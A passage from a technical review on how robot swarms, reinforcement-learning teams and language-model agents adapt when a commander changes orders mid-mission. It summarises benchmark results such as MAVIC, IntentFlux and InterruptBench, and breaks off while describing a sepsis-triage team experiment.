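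The penalty for keeping colleagues waiting had the same effect on the number of questions, for a more worrying reason. When the penalty was very high, Friday acted alone despite its poor judgement because it could not risk a slow answer. Such a rescue team might ask the fewest questions in its most urgent moments. Designers should therefore require an agent to ask before certain irreversible actions, even when its calculations favour acting alone. The model also assumes that the human always answers correctly, which is a strong assumption when a coordinator is handling several crises.

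### When a new command should wait

Even if every agent hears a new order at once, the best moment to act on it may come later. A robot swarm, a large group of simple machines that coordinate by reacting to their neighbours, needs time to settle after each command and may break up if the operator sends another too soon. The benefit of leaving the swarm alone for a while is called "neglect benevolence".

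Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, asked 21 people to steer 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre field with 40 hidden targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm found little. Each robot misjudged the ordered heading by a random amount, then corrected itself every two seconds by averaging its heading with its neighbours'. Participants could also switch on rules that kept the robots from drifting apart or crowding together.

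Everyone completed the task three times: without delay, with a ten-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display of the robots' predicted positions.

| Average per participant | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm (higher is better) | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

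With a delay, people waited to see the effect of one command before giving the next, and the swarm stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as considerable support for neglect benevolence. This evidence is indirect, though, because people found fewer targets with a delay than without one, and the experiment did not assign people to wait for different lengths of time.

The mathematical evidence is firmer. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved that the effect exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to send a command. For example, suppose a single drone is flying to a bridge 1,000 metres away, and its speed in metres per minute is always half its remaining distance in metres. The coordinator now wants it at the hospital, 400 metres along the same line. If the drone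 changes its destination at once, it slows down as it approaches the hospital and takes about 7.4 minutes to get within 10 metres. If it keeps heading for the bridge and changes destination as it passes over the hospital, it gets there in about one minute.

The benefit of waiting depends on how the machines move and is not a general law about teams, since a better controller would fly to the hospital at full speed. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that participants learned to approximate the best moment to redirect a swarm from one formation to another, and that a display showing the robots' progress towards agreement could help.

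When intent changes, the commander should still send the order immediately. The agents can accept the new purpose, stop anything it makes harmful, and delay only the manoeuvre. They should follow orders to stop and new safety limits as soon as they can do so safely. Research on swarms often leaves out changes of purpose. For instance, *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, a 2018 survey by Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, lists neglect benevolence among the factors that affect interaction but assumes that the mission's objectives stay fixed.

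### Central relay or local agreement

A team can receive its new orders from one central agent, or its members can reach agreement by talking to their neighbours. Central relay is quick and gives everyone the same version. If eight agents each have a 95% chance of interpreting an order correctly, and their mistakes are independent, all eight get it right 66% of the time. If one agent interprets the order and reliably passes on the result, all eight are right 95% of the time and all wrong the other 5%. A shared mistake can be more dangerous than a split team, because the commander sees no disagreement that would reveal the problem. It is also easier to prevent, since the commander only has to check one interpretation before it goes out.

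Local agreement has no single point of failure and can draw on what many agents have seen. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall simulated a swarm that chooses a site as honeybees do, with scouts recruiting others to sites they rate highly. An operator could place beacons that attracted robots weakly or strongly. In one test, traps unknown to the operator surrounded the best site. Strong beacons led at least 80% of the robots into the traps, compared with at most 21% for weak beacons. In another test, an operator with false information could use strong beacons to make the swarm choose any site. With weak beacons, the swarm chose the best site more often.

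But the swarm was not very reliable on its own. With 50 robots and six sites, it found the best site in 65% of runs. With 48 sites, it found the best one in only 39% of runs and took more than twice as long. Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that designers should moderate the operator's influence according to the operator's skill and information.

This is good advice for questions that the robots can answer by looking, such as which road is clear. It does not work for deciding the purpose of the mission, because the robots cannot sense that the coordinator has changed priorities. Averaging can even produce a result nobody wanted. Suppose six drones have heard the new order and head due east to the hospital, while two still head due north to search. If they average their headings as Walker's robots did, with every drone in contact with every other, all eight will fly roughly east-north-east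 and reach neither place. When their orders differ, drones should adopt the newest valid one, though they should still average their estimates of the wind.

Most teams should combine the two. One agent, the leader, interprets the commander's words, checks its interpretation with the commander and issues a numbered order, which the others pass from neighbour to neighbour. Any agent may still report a trap or a blocked road, or refuse an action that would seriously hurt someone. The team should also name a deputy in advance, who can relay the commander's latest order if the leader fails but should not invent a new purpose.

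Someone must also be responsible for checking that the switch is complete, because language-model agents on a team may each leave the checking to the others. The agents must also be able to act on the new order once they receive it. A team that has trained together for thousands of hours on one goal may keep its old coordination habits even after the order changes.

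## Can teams trained by reinforcement learning take up a new goal mid-mission?

Programmers wrote STEAM's rules for dropping a team goal. A team trained by trial and error learns only the behaviour that its reward produces, so it can take up a new goal only if its designers built that ability into the training, which few do. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, reports that methods for training several agents usually optimise a fixed objective or copy demonstrations collected beforehand. It found relatively little research on letting people guide such teams interactively.

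### How a team learns together

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents together to maximise a reward. It usually describes their task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which extends the POMDP to a team:

⟨I, S, A, T, R, Ω, O, γ⟩

I is the set of agents, S is the set of situations the world can be in, and A is the set of joint actions, with one action per agent in each. T gives the probability of each next situation after a joint action, and R is a single reward for the whole team. Ω is the set of observations the agents could make, and O gives the probability of each one. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a point earned 100 steps from now counts as about 0.37. The process is "decentralised" because each agent chooses its own action.

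Agent i acts by a policy

πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

which gives the probability of each action aᵢ after the history hᵢ of what that agent has seen and done. Training looks for the policies that earn the team the most discounted reward.

Designers normally train agents in a simulator, where they can use information that the agents will not have later. They commonly train two kinds of neural network. Each agent's actor is its policy and receives only that agent's observations. A critic, which can receive the state of the whole simulated town, estimates the team's future reward. The training algorithm shifts each actor towards actions that turned out better than the critic had estimated. After training, designers discard the critic, and each drone flies with only its actor. This method, called centralised training with decentralised execution, suits a rescue team because a drone that loses its link behind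 a hill can keep working.

If the designers trained the drones only to locate survivors, the coordinator's order to carry supplies appears nowhere in hᵢ and cannot affect what the drones do. The designers have to add the radio messages to the observations and also make the reward during training depend on the orders in them. If the reward is the same whatever the messages contain, training does not teach the drones to respond to them.

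### Goals as inputs

The most direct remedy is to train one policy for many goals:

πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ, g)

Here g is the current goal, and the reward depends on it too. To redirect the team, the commander changes g.

Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, trained such policies without a handwritten reward. A goal in their system is an outcome, such as a robot's position. The algorithm draws a goal and lets the agents pursue it for one episode, a complete run of the simulated task. It then looks at what the team actually achieved and learns from that as if it had been the goal. For example, a run that aimed for the school but ended at the bridge becomes a lesson in reaching the bridge. The critic scores an action by

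f(o, a, g) = −‖φ(o, a) − ψ(g)‖

where φ and ψ are networks that turn an observation and action, and a goal, into points in the same space. Training moves the points closer together when the action led to that outcome. The policy then favours actions whose points lie close to the goal's.

In four of five simulated StarCraft battles that rewarded only winning, this method was the only one to win any games. In the fifth, it won about three times as often as the best alternative. The StarCraft agents only ever had one goal, so these wins show that they learned to coordinate but not that they could change goals. The method also steered simulated robots, with a separate agent for each limb, to random points up to 10 metres away. Those goals changed between episodes but not during them.

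Nimonkar and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks are hard to express as goals. "Keep the hospital open tonight" is an example. A goal that specifies only an outcome also leaves out limits on how to reach it, such as staying away from the helicopter landing site.

*Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* (2025) divides a team goal among the agents, giving each only the parts it can influence. In the earthquake, a ground robot's part might be the crates at the hospital, and a drone's might be photographs of the road. This method also keeps the same team goal for a whole episode.

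By contrast, *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) presents a system in which objectives can appear and disappear while it is running. Each objective has its own policy, which bids for the right to choose the next action and bids more when its objective is urgent. When an objective is withdrawn, the system removes its policy, so that objective no longer affects the choice of actions. The objectives must all belong to one family, such as places to reach, so the coordinator could add another building to visit but not a new kind of task.

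### High-level choices and low-level skills

A hierarchy separates what to do from how to do it. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained three low-level policies for simulated fighter aircraft, one each for getting behind an opponent, attacking and evading. A high-level policy picks one of the three for each aircraft and chooses again after at most 15 low-level steps. Each low-level policy is paired with a set of situations in which it can start and a rule for when it ends.

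The researchers call the high-level policy the "commander", but it is a neural network trained to destroy opponents and avoid losses. No person gives it orders, and its goal never changes. Its win rates therefore measure how well it fights and are not evidence that it would follow a human commander.

A coordinator's order could select a skill directly or serve as an input to the high-level policy that chooses among skills, so the drones would not have to relearn how to fly when the mission changed from search to delivery. But the team can only do what its skills allow, and Selmonaj and colleagues note that fixed low-level controllers may limit adaptability in new situations. Each skill also has to work from wherever the previous one stopped. A delivery skill that always started at the depot in training may fail when a drone starts it above a collapsed school.

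Madison and colleagues add that most research on hierarchies covers only two levels, with human input at just one. In a real operation, the coordinator might change the mission's purpose while a team leader corrects one robot's route.

### A coach with the whole picture

*Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) keeps using a central agent, the "coach", after training. The coach sees the entire simulated world, while the players see only what is near them. Every few steps, the coach sends each player a strategy, a list of numbers that the player's policy takes as input. To keep players from learning to ignore these strategies, training rewards strategies that an observer could identify from what the player does next.

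To save messages, the coach sends a new strategy z only if it differs enough from the player's current one:

‖z_new − z_old‖ ≥ threshold

In a resource-collection game where agents joined and left, teams with a coach scored 124.9 on average when the coach sent strategies every four steps, using 25% of the messages that constant contact would need. The score was still 120.0 at 13% of the messages, but fell to 80.6 at 4%. A similar team without a coach scored 66.2, or 114.3 if every agent could see everything. In a simulated rescue game, where two to eight robots put out fires on a 10-by-10 grid of buildings, the coached team beat the other trained teams even with 15% of the messages.

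The team's membership changed in these games, but its goal stayed the same. An order could be another input to the coach, but no rescue coordinator has the coach's complete view during an earthquake. The rule for sending fewer messages is also risky for new limits. Liu and colleagues proved that a small threshold reduces reward by only a limited amount, assuming that small changes in strategy have small effects. A ban on one street might barely change the strategy's numbers and still save a life, so designers should send new orders and limits whatever the threshold.

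### Spoken instructions as cues

A coordinator working by radio needs to state goals in words rather than as a list of numbers. *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (Ravanbakhsh and Moradi, 2026) combines a hierarchy of policies with a language model. An operator might say, "Prioritize victims near the collapsed factory; avoid the northern chemical spill." The language model extracts priorities, hazards and tasks and puts them in a workspace that all the robots share. A high-level policy uses the workspace to choose strategies such as scouting or searching for victims, and each robot's low-level policy carries them out.

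They tested two drones and two ground robots in a two-dimensional simulated disaster, training each system for 2,000 episodes and repeating this 20 times.

| Result | No hierarchy or language | Hierarchy only | Hierarchy and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims rescued | 55–62% | 65–70% | 88–92% |
| Area covered | 63.4% | 78.2% | 92.5% |
| Subgoals that matched the operator's intent | Not given | About 60% | Nearly 90% |
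| Episodes that avoided marked hazards | Not given | About 55% | Over 70% |
| Spoken updates followed within a few steps | Not given | About 50% | 70–72% |

The last row is closest to an intent shift. The summary of results describes adaptation to human input as "immediate", which is fair for the updates the team followed, usually within one or two decisions. But the team failed to adapt to nearly three in ten updates. The system without language apparently had no way to interpret the updates, so its 50% probably reflects changes it would have made anyway. If so, language added only about 20 percentage points.

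Ravanbakhsh and Moradi list two more baselines: a single robot guided by language, and a language model that plans for the whole team without reinforcement learning. The reported results mostly omit these, so they do not show whether the language model would have been enough without the trained policies. Performance fell to about 62% of the full system's without language and to about 55% without the shared workspace. A team that depends this heavily on a shared workspace could have serious trouble when its radios fail.

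### A map the operator can redraw

All the results so far on trained teams come from simulation. Prabhakar, Abraham and colleagues (2020), in *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control*, also drove up to four real rovers in field tests run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Their controller plans each robot's movements as it goes, so it has no trained policy that a new goal could make outdated.

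The operator shades part of a map on a tablet, and the software turns the shading into a target distribution, the share of time that the robots should spend in each place. A team is "ergodic" with respect to this target if its time ends up divided in those proportions. Each robot steers to reduce the difference:

E = q Σₖ Λₖ (cₖ − φₖ)²

The formula breaks both distributions into wave-like patterns, from coarse to fine. For pattern k, cₖ describes where the team has spent its time and φₖ describes the target. Λₖ gives the coarse patterns more weight, and q sets the overall scale.

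A simpler version with two sectors and equal weights shows how it works. Suppose the rovers have divided their time equally between sectors 3 and 7, and the coordinator now wants 80% of it in sector 7. The difference is

(0.5 − 0.2)² + (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.18

The rovers reduce this to zero by spending more time in sector 7. They share their cₖ values to avoid duplicating one another's coverage, but each plans its own route.

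In the field, the rovers followed several redrawn maps in succession, and when hardware problems stopped two of them, the others carried on. These demonstrations included no competing method for comparison, and the finds that the rovers reacted to were simulated.

A map of where to spend time doesn't show what to do there, so it suits a search much better than a delivery. A rover that loses contact also keeps following the last map it received. Prabhakar and colleagues regard this as robustness, and during a search it usually is, but if the coordinator has since redrawn the map, the rover is acting on outdated intent.

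### Changing the order during training

A team that has one goal per episode may have practised both searching and delivering, but never delivering from the middle of a half-finished search. Lin, Marchesini and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore change the order at random times within each episode. For a rescue team, their method, MAVIC, would work like this:

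1. Start without a special order. Each agent chooses a macro-action, which is an action that takes many steps, such as flying to the depot.
2. When any agent finishes its macro-action, draw a new order with a fixed probability. If there is one, interrupt every agent and have each choose again, using its own history and the wording of the order.
3. Record what happened and which order applied before and after each macro-action.
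4. Correct the recorded rewards wherever the order changed, then update the actors and critics.

Suppose an episode has 30 decision points, and a new order arrives at each with probability 0.1. An average episode then contains three changes of order, and only 4% of episodes contain none. But 20 possible orders allow 380 different changes from one order to another, so each comes up only about once in 127 episodes. Designers may need to sample the rare but dangerous changes more often.

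Without the correction in step 4, agents can learn the wrong lesson. Say that coordinators sometimes ban flights over the gasworks mid-mission. Crossing the gasworks earns a drone 5 points more than going round, and the rest of the search is worth 50 either way. There is a 10% chance that the ban arrives during the crossing, in which case the drone loses 100 points. Ignoring the discount, the two routes are worth:

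Crossing: 5 + 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (50 − 100) = 45

Going round: 50

The drone learns to avoid the gasworks even when no ban is in force. MAVIC prevents this by changing the reward r whenever an order c gives way to a new order c′:

r ← r + γ^τ [V(h′, c) − V(h′, c′)]

V is the critic's estimate of future reward, h′ is the history at the moment of the change, and τ is how long the macro-action lasted. If the ban arrives mid-crossing, the estimate is 50 under the old order and −50 under the new one, so the correction adds the difference, 100, to the 5 points for crossing. The usual calculation then adds the −50, for a total of 55. Crossing is now worth 55 whether or not the ban arrives, and the drone crosses until the coordinator forbids it.

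Lin and colleagues compared MAVIC against two alternatives, the same training without the correction and training with one order per episode. "Task score" is the reward when nobody gives orders, and "compliance" is the share of randomly timed orders that the team follows.

| Training | Box pushing: task score, compliance | Warehouse: task score, compliance | Kitchen: task score, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
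| MAVIC | 288, 99% | 439, 93% | 122, 99% |
| No correction | 271, 5% | 359, 92% | 4, 93% |
| One order per episode | 268, 6% | 454, 86% | 104, 99% |
| No orders at all | 290, not applicable | 474, not applicable | 152, not applicable |

In box pushing, following the order meant giving up a reward of 300 points, and only the MAVIC agents did so reliably. In the kitchen, the agents without the correction avoided a chopping board that they needed, even when nobody had banned it. Training with one order per episode did well on compliance in the kitchen and fairly well in the warehouse, but its results varied widely between runs. MAVIC agents scored about a fifth lower in the kitchen than agents that never had to follow orders. All three tasks were simulations with two or three trained agents.

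Lin and colleagues proved that a policy optimal for the corrected problem is also optimal for each order alone. The proof does not guarantee that training will find such a policy, and they claim no stronger convergence guarantee than that of the method they built on.

The correction also has a disadvantage for commanders. It values every action as if the current order will last, so drones have no reason to prepare for the next one. A sensible human searcher who expected the hospital to need help would keep some battery in reserve, but a MAVIC drone would do so only if its current order, or the reward for the search itself, called for it.

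### Orders the team has never met

Random switching prepares a team only for orders on the designers' list. MAVIC agents followed three unfamiliar phrasings at least 99% of the time. But when Lin and colleagues gave them irrelevant or impossible instructions, such as "fly" and "spin around the room", the agents mostly chose the same macro-action for all of them.

A policy network always produces some action, so a team may set off promptly without having understood the order. Designers could add a separate check that compares each order with those in training and prompts the commander to clarify any that differ too much. A language model might also translate an unfamiliar order into goals the team was trained on, or plan the whole response without such training.

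Agents can fail at a familiar goal when the setting changes. *Brittle by Design?* (2026) describes a way to test this, in which researchers train coordinators for a simulated firefighting fleet on one scenario and then give them another scenario of the same mission. In one training scenario, set in the Pyrenees, scores were negative because the fleet was too small for the fire. Testers should therefore check that a new goal is achievable before blaming the agents for a low score.

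### Habits that only familiar teammates understand

In self-play, agents train only with copies of themselves, so they can develop private conventions. For example, two drones might learn that whichever turns left first will search the north. If only one drone receives a new order and turns left to reach the depot, the other will head south as usual, and neither will search the north.

*IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) cites research in which agents that won every game in self-play won none with new partners. This doesn't always happen. In the paper's own test with mixed types of agents, agents trained by a simple method in which each learns independently coped with new teammates about as well as agents trained with a rotating set of partners.

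When an order reaches only part of a team, the agents that received it start to behave like partners the others have never trained with. Research on ad hoc teamwork, which studies cooperation between such partners, is therefore relevant even to a team that trained together. One approach is to train with many different partners, so that no single convention always works. Another, called Other-Play, randomly swaps equivalent labels during training so that agents cannot rely on arbitrary choices. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) instead encourages agents to coordinate by attending to the same prominent objects, which a new partner can also see. This improved coordination with unknown partners.

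Agents can also estimate what type of teammate they have and adapt to it. But according to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), methods that do this typically assume that a teammate's type never changes. That assumption fails in a split team, where a teammate's type changes mid-task.

In *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024), an agent in a simulated kitchen worked with one set of partners for five episodes and then, without warning, with another set for five more. Its success rate was 0.435, compared with 0.553 when the partners stayed the same and about 0.12 for two other methods. The agent detected the change from the reward it was receiving, but a drone in the field usually receives no reward. Adaptation can also be too slow for a rescue, which is a single episode. The agents in *CooT* (2025) improved over about 15 episodes with a new partner.

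More general learners have not solved the problem. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested two methods that adapt from their history of play without further training. With unseen partners in another simulated kitchen, both often did worse than agents acting at random, and neither clearly improved with experience. The partners' policies stayed fixed, so the task was easier than working with a teammate who has just changed goals.

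Simulated teams have coped better when a member leaves. In *One Policy, Many Bodies* (2026), five simulated figures carry a table until one lets go and walks away. The other four spread out and carry it to its destination. They can do this because their policy takes the current team members as input at every step.

Designers could treat each teammate's current order the same way. If a teammate broadcasts that it is following order 15, a drone does not have to infer this from the teammate's left turn. The policy would need these numbers as inputs and training with teammates on different orders. MAVIC doesn't provide that training because it interrupts every agent at once. A modified version could deliver each new order to each agent with probability 0.95 and resend it later to those that missed it. With eight agents, about a third of the orders would then reach only part of the team at first.

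## How well do language-model agents follow instructions that change?

A policy trained by trial and error can respond only to the kinds of orders its designers included in training. A language model can interpret almost anything a coordinator might say, so it is an obvious choice for agents whose mission may change. But the agent also has to stop acting on the old order, which is difficult because the model chooses each step based on its context, a running record of messages, actions and results. A withdrawn instruction stays in the context, and the only sign that it no longer applies is a later message cancelling it.

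### Conversations in which the task changes

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built a benchmark called IntentFlux to measure how much these leftovers matter. They take a task with a checkable answer, such as a coding problem or a database query, and split it into a set of goals, G. A simulated user then reaches those goals by a roundabout route, using three kinds of edit:

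Add(g): G → G ∪ {g}

Delete(g): G → G \ {g}

Replace(g, g′): G → (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}

A coordinator might ask for supplies at the school by five o'clock, tell the robots to avoid the river road, change the destination to the hospital, and finally reopen the river road. The remaining goal is to get supplies to the hospital by five. In IntentFlux, the goals that remain at the end are always those of the original task, so the original grading program can still grade the answer. Zhang and colleagues could therefore give a model the same task all at once or through a changing conversation, and compare the results. They included a withdrawn requirement only if still obeying it would change the grade.

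The last message asks for the answer without repeating the current requirements. The hard version allows up to five replaced values per goal and up to five withdrawn requirements, although the average in a trial run on 627 tasks was only about two of each. The table shows the share of 125 test tasks that each model got fully right.

| Model | Task given at once | Easy changes | Hard changes |
|---|---|---|---|
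| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.224 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.232 |

The first column makes the models look weaker than they are. In 42 of the tasks, the model writes a summary or description, which usually gets partial credit, and Gemini 3.5 Flash never got full marks on these. On the other 83, it was right 79 times when it received the task all at once and 33 times after the hard changes.

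All eight models lost more than half of their fully correct answers in the hard version. They are older than the strongest models of December 2026, which may do better. But the eight models come from several developers and had similar losses, so a quirk of one company's training is unlikely to be the cause.

Long conversations can lower a model's score even when the requirements stay the same, so Zhang and colleagues ran a control on Qwen3.5-122B. The user gave the final requirements in the first message and spent the rest of an equally long conversation confirming them. The model's mean score, which includes partial credit, was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in the control and 0.469 when the requirements changed, so length explains little of the overall loss. On maths problems, however, the score fell from 0.952 to 0.667 in both long conversations. Zhang and colleagues attribute the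 drop in the control to the model committing to an answer too early.

The agents often left out a withdrawn goal, as they should, but failed in some other way. When a task required the agent to call a software function, a common mistake was to put a new value in the wrong slot. For example, an agent told to send supplies to the hospital instead of the school might enter the hospital as the place to collect them. Robots that take orders as records with fixed fields would be exposed to this kind of mistake.

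Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-122B on 100 tasks in which it had to act, such as placing delivery orders and booking travel. It scored 0.697 when it received the whole task at once and 0.594 when the requirements changed. When the user finished by restating everything that was still wanted, the score rose to 0.720. The model fully completed 19% of tasks in all three conditions, so the difference was in partial credit. A commander who changes an order several times can likewise end with one complete statement of the current purpose and limits.

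### Keeping a list of what still applies

Commanders won't always have time for that, so software could keep the statement up to date. Zhang and colleagues' system, StateForge, uses a model called a tracker to maintain a list of the requirements in force. After each message, the tracker deletes anything the user has replaced or withdrawn, along with any conclusions the agent drew from it. Suppose the coordinator closes the river road, and the agent concludes that the ground robots must take the hill route. When the road reopens, the tracker should remove both the closure and the conclusion that the robots must take the hill route. The agent then sees the updated list just before the newest message.

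The table gives Qwen3.5-122B's mean scores on conversations of medium difficulty. (Its scores vary a lot between experiments in this work, so comparisons are safe only within one experiment.)

| What the model had to work from | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | 0.367 |
| A rolling summary of the conversation | 0.354 |
| A version compacted in two stages | 0.392 |
| The full conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
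| The full conversation and a perfectly correct list | 0.549 |
| The final task in a single message | 0.778 |

Summaries help little because they can keep an old value alongside its replacement without making clear which one applies. StateForge recovered about a quarter of the loss, but its particular design may not be the reason. In a rerun, StateForge scored 0.428 and a plain recap that used the same amount of computation scored 0.441, which is too close to tell apart. Having a model restate the current requirements before it acts may be enough. If that recap were read out over the radio, the commander could also correct it.

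Even with a perfect list, the model scored far below its single-message result when the old conversation was still in its context. This suggests giving a fresh agent only the current order and the facts that are still true, though it is hard to decide which facts to keep. *GitHarness* (2026) avoids a full restart by saving successive versions of the agent's work, as programmers do with code. When the requirements change, it returns to a version that fits them and redoes only the parts that the change affects.

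Tracking may not need a large model. A tracker with 9 billion parameters did about as well as one with 122 billion. Trackers with 4 billion or fewer were clearly worse, except for the smallest one after Zhang and colleagues gave it extra training. A ground robot might therefore be able to run its own tracker onboard.

Designers must also decide how strongly the list constrains the agent. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compares showing the agent a checklist, giving it a directive at each turn, and using a gate to refuse any action that violates the current state of the task. A gate offers the firmest protection against outdated intent, provided its record is current. If a drone behind a hill missed the hospital order, its gate could keep blocking the delivery even after a teammate asked for it.

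### Interrupting an agent at work

In most IntentFlux tasks, the model only has to answer at the end, so it has no half-finished work to deal with. *When Users Change Their Mind*, an earlier paper with a nearly identical title, tested agents that were already working. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 web tasks on a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, a shop's management system and a map. The researchers ran each agent on an initial request and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted a message from the user and let the agent continue, with the effects of its earlier actions still in place.

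The message added, revised or retracted a requirement. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed the way the user wanted in the end. The figures in brackets are for agents that never received the message.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
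| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

An agent that missed a revision almost always failed, because it was working from a wrong detail. Missing a retraction did less damage, since an agent that obeys an unnecessary limit can still reach the right result. The researchers meant every message to be essential, but Opus 4.5 completed 30% of the retraction tasks without the retraction, so many of the withdrawn limits evidently didn't affect the outcome.

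Most of the agents that adapted did so quickly. With additions, Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of tasks within ten actions of the message and 55% within thirty. An agent that has not adapted after ten or so actions is therefore unlikely to recover by itself, and a person or another agent should probably step in. (Ten clicks on a website don't correspond to any particular number of minutes in the air.)

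InterruptBench has no comparison with agents that received the final request at the start, so these scores do not isolate the effect of changing the request. Some of the failures must come from the difficulty of the web tasks. IntentFlux includes that comparison, so it is better evidence that changing the request does harm.

In another test, the user sent three messages of mixed types during one task. Opus 4.5 completed 42% of these tasks and Mistral Large 3 completed 14%. DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse with three messages than with two, even though the third contained information it needed.

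The researchers also varied when the message arrived. Opus 4.5 did better with late messages, scoring 57% when the message came 80% of the way through and 47% when it came at 20%, while Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse with late messages. They conclude that large models can repair work in progress, while that work hinders smaller models. But three of the four rows of results for Haiku 4.5 are identical to DeepSeek-V3.1's, including the scores on each site, so at least one set is probably a copying error. The experiment needs to be rerun to check the claim about smaller models.

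In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user said that the trip would start from a museum called Randyland. The route on the map still began at the old starting point, and the agent reported the times for that route. A drone could easily fail in the same way, by confirming the hospital order while its autopilot still held a waypoint for the search. A read-back shows that the model has registered the new order, but the team also needs to check the drone's actual settings against it.

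### Which finished steps can an agent take back?

A waypoint is easy to change, but by the time a new order arrives, the agent may have done things that are harder to reverse. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by what the agent can do about them afterwards.

| Class | Example from the earthquake | If the new order conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
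| Idempotent (changes nothing outside the agent) | Photographing a bridge | Nothing to undo |
| Reversible | Switching on a landing beacon | Switch it off |
| Compensable | Leaving crates at the wrong building | Send a robot back for them, and accept the delay |
| Irreversible | Giving the only medical kit to someone who uses it | No remedy, so the team cannot fully carry out the new order |

When an agent adapts to a new request, its total loss is the loss from making amends plus the value of the work it abandons. Zhai and colleagues propose a rule for limiting this loss. The agent finds its earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, keeps everything before that action, undoes or compensates for the rest, and plans again from there. They prove that this minimises the total loss if the agent has to rewind to a single point and if rewinding further always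 increases the loss.

The first condition is restrictive. Suppose a ground robot leaves crates at the school and then maps three blocked streets, and the coordinator now wants the crates at the hospital. Under the rule, the robot would fetch the crates, but it would also cut the street survey from its context because it came later, even though keeping the survey would be better. The theory also doesn't account for time already spent, which matters more to a drone than to a web agent. A drone that has flown across town to take a photograph has changed nothing on the ground, but it may not have enough battery left for a delivery.

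Zhai and colleagues tested the rule with DeepSeek-V3, an older model, on event planning, travel booking and report publishing, all with simulated tools. Each new request contradicted a compensable step the agent had already taken. A separate model graded the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the new request | Quality | Finished steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Agent knew the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
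| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.4 |
| Rewind to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.8 |
| Carry on with the new request added | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the new request | 1.99 | 0 |

Rewinding gave about the same quality as a full restart and wasted far less work. Carrying on did just as well as rewinding when the user added a requirement (3.63 against 3.60), but worse when the user imposed a new restriction (1.92 against 2.72). An agent therefore benefits from working out which kind of change it faces before deciding what to undo.

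A team can delay the steps that commit it to one plan, which matters because even a better planner cannot retrieve a kit that someone has used. If the coordinator may still change the destination, the ground robots can load the supplies and drive the part of the route that both destinations share. They commit to one destination only when they leave the shared route or unload.

### Teams that leave the checking to each other

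Every agent in a team can do its own job properly while nobody checks the overall result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that ran on the same Claude model. In each team, a manager split a software project into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. The coders shared a workspace but could not message each other.

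One project was a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people, for an average of

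(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The experiment set two deliberately incompatible goals and measured which one the agents favoured. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught.

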